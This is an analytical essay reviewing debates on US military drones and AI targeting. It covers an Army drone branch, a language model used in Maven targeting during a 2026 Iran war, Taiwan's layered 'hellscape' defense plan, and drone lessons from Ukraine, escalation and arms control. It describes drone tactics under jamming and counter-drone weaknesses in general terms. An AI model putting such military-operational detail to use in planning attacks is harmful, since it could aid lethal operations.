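The Modern War Institute seems to have published no article devoted to Replicator. The closest is *Imagining a US Army Drone Corps*, a proposal by Lieutenant Colonel Joshua Suthoff, a former cavalry squadron commander. He mentions Replicator once, to ask what use a large stock of drones would be without experts to operate them.

Suthoff wants the Army to create a drone branch with its own officers, training and career paths, as the artillery has. He writes that in most battalions, flying drones is an extra duty for soldiers who vary in skill and eventually leave the unit. Operators can be trained quickly, but learning to coordinate many drones with artillery and ground troops takes much longer, and the Army loses that experience when soldiers leave. He also wants the Army to stop treating drones as mainly an intelligence tool, since they now also attack targets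 and lay mines.

Suthoff's main practical idea is a "robotics recon strike squadron" in each division, commanded by a lieutenant colonel. The Army would form it largely from existing robotics platoons, so it would need few extra people. The squadron would set training standards across the division and send its own drone units ahead of the infantry and armor to find and strike the enemy. He suggests the squadron could give the Army a portable version of the Navy's "hellscape" to use in other conflicts.

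Congress considered a drone corps in a draft of the 2025 defense bill, but Army leaders opposed it. SOFX's *Army Leader Dismisses House Proposal for Drone Branch Creation* reports that Gabe Camarillo, then the Army's under secretary, argued that every kind of unit would have to use drones and defend against them. Neil Hollenbeck, writing for the Army War College, fears a repeat of the early days of tanks and aircraft, when separate branches coordinated badly with everyone else. He would prefer a smaller experimental drone unit inside an existing division or corps.

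Suthoff and Hollenbeck disagree less than they first appear to. Both want a deployable drone unit within a larger formation, but they differ on whether its soldiers should belong to a separate branch. Hegseth has since moved some way toward Suthoff's position. Along with the new command, he announced job specialties in autonomy for each military department, which should let people build a career in drones. Suthoff's argument about expertise is persuasive, but he cites no trial in which specialists outperformed soldiers who operate drones as an extra duty. The Army could compare the two groups fairly cheaply at its training centers.

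### AI in targeting and planning

US forces have moved faster with AI software than with drones. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe the software's role in the 2026 war with Iran in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine unconnected with MWI. They write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign had reached 13,000 strikes after 38 days.

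The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar total but describes a longer history. Maven has been in development since 2017 and has mostly relied on computer vision, an older kind of AI that picks out objects in images, adding the newest language models only recently. The speed in Iran therefore came from nine years of work, and it is hard to say how much of it to credit to Claude. A count of strikes also doesn't show how many hit the right target or how carefully people checked the list. Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, and the PLA would put far more pressure on the networks Maven needs.

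The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* is more doubtful about putting AI into physical machines soon. It uses autonomous drones as its case study and draws on its author's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian forces, companies and academics. Replicator is consistent with that doubt. The military can add a new model to a platform that headquarters already use, whereas a new drone needs a factory, a budget line and trained operators.

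Evidence of AI use below the level of a major headquarters comes mainly from exercises. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three staff members of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe using AI at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Officers talked through their plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed the conversation. Half an hour later, an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders had produced a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's operations order from their plan.

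Another account of a rotation at the center, in April 2026, also found AI more useful for paperwork than for tactics. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an officer named Bell, who said the tools sped up orders, so subordinate units could start preparing sooner. He found them poor at developing courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from, but thought AI could help test plans people had written. This is useful testimony from people who tried the tools under pressure, but it comes from individual rotations without a comparison group. It may also become outdated quickly because the models are improving fast.

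Better models may not be enough. Marine Corps Command and Staff College students used a language model in several planning exercises, and according to an account in War on the Rocks, the problem "is rarely technical." Planning teams took their present form before generative AI existed, and a staff that keeps all its old meetings and roles will tend to use the new tool only for minor tasks. Bell complained about the quality of the output, so both explanations are probably partly true. Giving a reorganized staff and a conventional one the same model and problem would separate the two explanations.

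Soldiers also have to decide how far to trust the software. Paul Lushenko, who has surveyed military attitudes to AI, calls the relationship between US troops and AI an "uneasy partnership" in the title of his contribution to the Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers*. Surveys are a sensible way to find out whether soldiers would accept a tool and which features make them more willing to use it. They are weaker evidence of behavior, since an officer who reports distrusting the software may still follow its recommendation during a night attack.

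More trust is not always better. Soldiers who trust a bad system too much will repeat its mistakes, which was Ropelewski's worry about officers who defer to software. A good system will be wasted if soldiers trust it too little. A survey of trust is much more informative when researchers can compare it with the system's actual error rate.

Comparing how American and Chinese soldiers trust AI would require putting the same survey questions to PLA officers. Foreign researchers are unlikely to get that chance, and officers who did answer might say what they thought the party wanted to hear. The American survey results can help the US Army decide how to train its soldiers, but they cannot show that those soldiers trust AI more wisely than their Chinese counterparts do.

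## Whether military AI deters war or makes it more likely

The main strategic argument for cheap drones in the Pacific is that they could prevent a war over Taiwan. If Chinese leaders expect to lose too many ships crossing the Taiwan Strait, they may never order an invasion. But drones and AI could also make war more likely if each side fears falling behind or if weapons act too quickly for anyone to stop a crisis.

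### The hellscape plan

In June 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, proposed an "unmanned hellscape" in which American drones would delay an invasion of Taiwan to give other forces time to arrive. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026) turns the idea into a plan for Taiwan's own forces. American troops outside Taiwan would need long-range drones, which are expensive and therefore scarce, while Taiwanese troops could use many cheap short-range ones. The plan is also meant to work if the United States stays out of the war.

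They expect China to open with thousands of air and missile strikes, and they advise Taiwan's forces to hide and disperse instead of trying to shoot everything down. Once the fleet sailed, it would meet four layers of attack:

| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, antiship missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
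| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, minelaying drones, medium-range attack drones | Slow the landing craft and push them into predictable routes |
| Last 5 km | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft on their final run |
| The beach | Small drones, mines, antitank missiles | Pin down the troops who get ashore |

The drones would need some autonomy because the PLA would jam their signals. Far from shore, they would head for the fleet's general location and attack any ship their sensors found. Near the beach, a soldier would pick a target and software would keep the drone on course after the link failed.

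The outer layer depends much more on expensive missiles than talk of cheap drones suggests. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about 10 ships, seven of them hit by the missiles. Taiwan's recent order of 400 Harpoons is enough for eight such raids, which would damage about 80 ships if the rate held. China has more than 140 major surface combatants.

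But the PLA could fail without losing its whole fleet. By one estimate, it can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, while the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. The same ships would have to cross repeatedly, so any ship Taiwan disabled on the first crossing would be missing from later ones.

### Hutto's objections

Wes Hutto, who teaches at a US Air Force strategy school, replied in a May 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation but thinks Taiwan's armed forces and voters would not accept it.

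Hutto thinks armed forces buy fighters and warships partly to show that their country is sovereign, which matters a great deal to Taiwan because few governments recognize it. Taiwan has over 100 F-16s but fewer than 50 medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell also criticize the military's conservatism, citing $16 billion for eight submarines and $8.1 billion for new F-16s. They treat this conservatism as a procurement problem that Taiwan's president can fix by moving money and ordering a review of drone doctrine. Hutto sees it as a matter of identity, which would be much harder to change.

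Events since May count somewhat against Hutto. In June the defense ministry revived a drone bill worth NT$210 billion (US$6.6 billion), Liao (2026) reported in *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*. The money would buy coastal surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and small explosive boats, according to Chuang (2026) in *Taiwan's NT$210B drone bill sparks debate over defense self-reliance and industrial strategy*. The request suggests that the ministry doesn't consider drones unworthy of a sovereign state. But it asked for them in addition to its conventional weapons, so Hutto may still be right that it won't trade conventional weapons for drones.

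He also worries about the public's will to fight. If the PLA broke out from the beaches, he expects Taiwan's last defense to be an uprising in Taipei and the nearby mountains. He cites a survey in which most respondents who had confidence in the military were also willing to defend the island. He fears that replacing familiar weapons with drones would weaken that confidence, but he concedes that the survey doesn't prove this. Confidence could easily rise instead if people saw drones sink landing craft in exercises. Researchers could test the effect by describing a drone-heavy force to half of a survey's respondents and a conventional one to the rest. Pettyjohn and Campbell say little about public opinion except that Taiwan has failed to mobilize society.

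The 2026 budget fight is the best test of the premise that Taiwan's parties are divided. The Democratic Progressive Party holds the presidency and the Kuomintang controls the legislature, and Hutto writes that they disagree even on whether Beijing is a real threat. According to *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support* (Chuang 2026), the cabinet asked for a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, but the legislature passed an opposition-backed version capped at NT$780 billion. Liao reports that in May lawmakers removed the items that favored domestic industry. Three months earlier, Pettyjohn and Campbell had recommended more money for Taiwanese drones, without discussing the party split.

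So far this fits Hutto's account. On 27 August, however, the legislature passed a drone bill that caps spending at NT$240 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026), more than the cabinet had requested. Lawmakers had rejected the cabinet's text and adopted the opposition's, and *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026) describes the program's future as uncertain. In early September the cabinet proposed a further NT$145.7 billion for defense, including drones and missiles (Singsit, *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*, 2026). The parties evidently don't need to agree about Beijing to vote for drones, but their dispute has already set Taiwan back by months.

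Hutto's fear that Taiwan would become an armed camp is harder to assess. He points out that Taiwanese people remember martial law and may not want trenches and prepared positions around their cities. But he doesn't estimate how many extra defenders the plan requires, and Taiwan's military now has a chronic shortage of personnel. He argues more convincingly that Ukraine's experience does little to recommend the plan, since denying Russia a quick victory has led to more than four years of attrition.

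Hutto concludes that the United States must commit itself clearly to defending Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell answer that President Trump has been equivocal and that American weapons arrive slowly. Replicator's late deliveries support the second point. Hutto's own argument also weakens his conclusion, because he writes that a complete American withdrawal may be the only thing that would make Taiwan's military change. If so, a firmer American promise would remove the pressure to buy drones. Still, he accepts that Taiwan could, with American backing, build something like a hellscape alongside its existing forces. The hellscape and the American commitment would then both give Beijing reason to doubt that an invasion would work.

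### What the production gap proves

Taiwan can produce an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, while Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month, or 2.4 million a year. That is at least 240 times Taiwan's output. They also give a total of 4.5 million for Ukraine in 2025, which doesn't match the monthly figure and would make the ratio at least 450 to 1. On either figure, Taiwan could replace lost drones only far more slowly than Ukraine can.

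Taiwan doesn't need 240 times as many drones as it makes now, because it has few beaches suitable for a large landing, while Ukraine has to supply an 800-mile front year after year. The hellscape plan calls for tens of thousands of drones. A stock of 50,000 would take five years to build at 10,000 a year, but less than four months at the 180,000 a year that Taiwan hopes to reach by 2028.

Taiwan's stock of drones on the first day of a war would also matter more than its monthly output, because Chinese missiles could reach its factories and resupply by sea would be dangerous. Taiwan's production figure covers small drones, which would be useful mainly in the last 5 km, so it is weak evidence of whether Taiwan could make enough drone boats and long-range attack drones for the outer layer.

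### Lessons from Ukraine

Ukraine uses up so many drones partly because each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's. Zachary Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta described this cycle in a 2024 article for the Modern War Institute. Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot and on satellite navigation, and jammers can disrupt both cheaply. Designers respond with radios that hop between frequencies, navigation that works without satellites, and software that recognizes a target the pilot has already chosen. These changes make jamming less useful, so defenders have to turn to guns, nets, lasers or microwaves.

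Laser and microwave defenses against drones have weaknesses too. A laser typically has to stay on a drone for several seconds, and rain or smoke can disrupt it, so an attacker can wait for bad weather. The US Army paid about $16.5 million each for four prototype microwave weapons, which makes them tempting targets. Ukraine's military claims to field improvements every three months, a pace the American procurement system cannot match.

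Neither Russia nor Ukraine keeps an advantage for long. In their Modern War Institute article, Bendett and Kirichenko report that Ukraine decided in February 2024 to create a separate drone force and that Russia announced its own that December. Russia introduced drones guided by fiber-optic cable in 2024 and Ukraine quickly adopted them, according to an interview with Bendett in International Policy Digest.

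AI had a smaller part in this than the official announcements implied. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions using only ground and aerial drones, but it needed many people to operate them. Bendett and Kirichenko think Russian claims about robots that choose their own targets probably refer to software that finishes an attack a human has approved. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. However, Bendett and Kirichenko wrote in January 2025, and several of those three-month cycles have passed since.

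The link between jamming and autonomy seen in Ukraine should also hold in Taiwan, and the hellscape plan already assumes it. But Taiwan probably wouldn't have as much time to adapt as Ukraine has had. A landing could succeed or fail in days, so Taiwan would have to guess correctly beforehand how the PLA would jam and shoot down its drones. The PLA can also study the war in Ukraine, and it is already looking for ways to protect amphibious armor.

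Small drones that kill infantry in Ukraine cannot sink a warship 60 km offshore. The Black Sea is a closer parallel to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian ships there. But Ukraine could choose when to attack, while Taiwan would have to stop an escorted fleet whenever China launched it. In Taiwan's favor, ships cannot dig in, and landing craft have only guns and shoulder-fired missiles to defend against aircraft.

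Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive as countermeasures improve. Kallenborn and Plichta expect the balance between drones and defenses to vary by place and to develop differently on land and at sea. Ukraine's experience therefore doesn't show that drones will always favor the defender, and the hellscape concept depends on their doing so in the Taiwan Strait.

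### Is it an arms race?

Bendett and Kirichenko call the contest in Ukraine an arms race, as does War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejects the term for the wider military competition in AI, including between the United States and China. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that countries adopt it for many reasons besides weapons.

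Scharre's main test comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by the rivalry itself. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race exceeded 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, so AI spending could have doubled without much effect on the total. But we can't tell from a single year's figure how fast AI spending was growing, which is what most people who talk about an AI arms race have in mind.

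The case for the term is better now than in 2021. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request of $53.6 billion for drones, drone defenses and related work is more than ten times Scharre's figure, although it covers a lot besides AI. The number of Chinese contract awards counted by McFaul and colleagues also rose, but that number does not measure total spending. Hicks announced Replicator explicitly as an answer to China's mass.

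At least on the American side, that looks like an arms race in the ordinary sense of rivals building up weapons in response to each other. Wallace's definition is harder to meet. The wars in Ukraine and Iran also drove American spending, and nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable figure for what the PLA spends on AI. Scharre himself accepts that an "arms race in speed" could develop, in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving in response to each other.

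### How speed and fear could cause escalation

Scharre thinks competition in military AI could leave both the United States and China less safe. He starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and its rival feels threatened and arms too. If one side lets machines make more decisions so that it can react faster, the other has to follow or risk losing. In 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if rivals' machines made quicker decisions, "even if they're bad."

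Political leaders might eventually be unable to stop a fight before their own forces widened it. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can stop two navies from fighting. The comparison makes this kind of escalation plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

Fear of falling behind could also lead a military to skip tests. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case is good evidence that deadlines lead to accidents but weaker evidence that rivalry does, because the program manager blamed a funding deadline. Unlike an aircraft crash at home, an accident in which an autonomous drone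 sinks a Chinese ship during a crisis might start a war.

The hellscape is meant for defense, but it also carries escalation risks. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to decide early about mining the approaches to its beaches, and they suggest mines that aircraft could lay during a crisis. PLA commanders would then have a reason to strike before the mines were in the water. Taiwan's drone program is due to run until 2031, while Xi wants the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. A leader who expected Taiwan to become much harder to invade might prefer to attack sooner.

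AI can speed up military decisions even when no weapon acts by itself. In the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, wants AI to help find targets and match weapons to them, but he rejects methods whose results cannot be explained. Commanders are legally responsible for judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, and they cannot do that from an unexplained result. He adds that advanced neural networks need large labeled datasets, which units in the field often lack.

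He also doubts that general-purpose language models understand an order to "destroy" a target, which in Army usage means damaging it so badly that it cannot do its main job for the rest of the mission. That objection is weaker now, since a current model can easily apply such a definition. His demand for fixed points at which a person must decide has become more important. By his standard a language model is a black box too, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Yet on the first day of the Iran war, US Central Command used a language model to produce roughly 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds, so proper checks would have needed many officers working in parallel.

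Two recent critiques argue that fully autonomous weapons get too much attention. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the spread of modern AI into many kinds of military operation is the more urgent problem. *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticizes AI companies for drawing red lines around extreme cases while they help build software that selects and ranks targets. It also objects that militaries deploy these tools without transparent testing, which is close to Scharre's worry about rushed weapons.

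### Restraint and arms control

Scharre proposes that states test AI weapons thoroughly, keep people in effective control and encourage rivals to do the same. They could share some information about their testing, issue joint declarations or agree on codes of conduct. He accepts that Russia and China may not cooperate in good faith, so his first priority is improving the Pentagon's own testing. Wortzel similarly proposes confidence-building measures with China.

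In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that any AI arms control agreement would help Beijing. They expect that American companies would comply because courts would enforce the agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side cheated. They also think China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind in advanced models and chips. In their view, inspectors could not verify compliance because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

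The verification argument is strong against a treaty that limits how capable AI may become. It is weaker against Scharre's measures, most of which don't require counting or capping anything. The historical examples are less convincing. Dodge and Hochberg write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, which was a failure of enforcement, not detection. They also disclose that Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which contains the verification argument. This is a good reason to check the section's sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

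Their alternative is to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise. Such a ban would not depend on a promise from Beijing, but governments would need to know where the chips go. They acknowledge that enforcement has gaps. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible, but Scharre blames the pressure to move quickly for skipped tests. Careful testing would be worthwhile even if China cheated, because a military benefits from weapons that work. Human control is harder to justify because a commander who waits for a person to approve each shot could lose to an enemy who doesn't, and neither government could easily check what the other's software would do once a war began.
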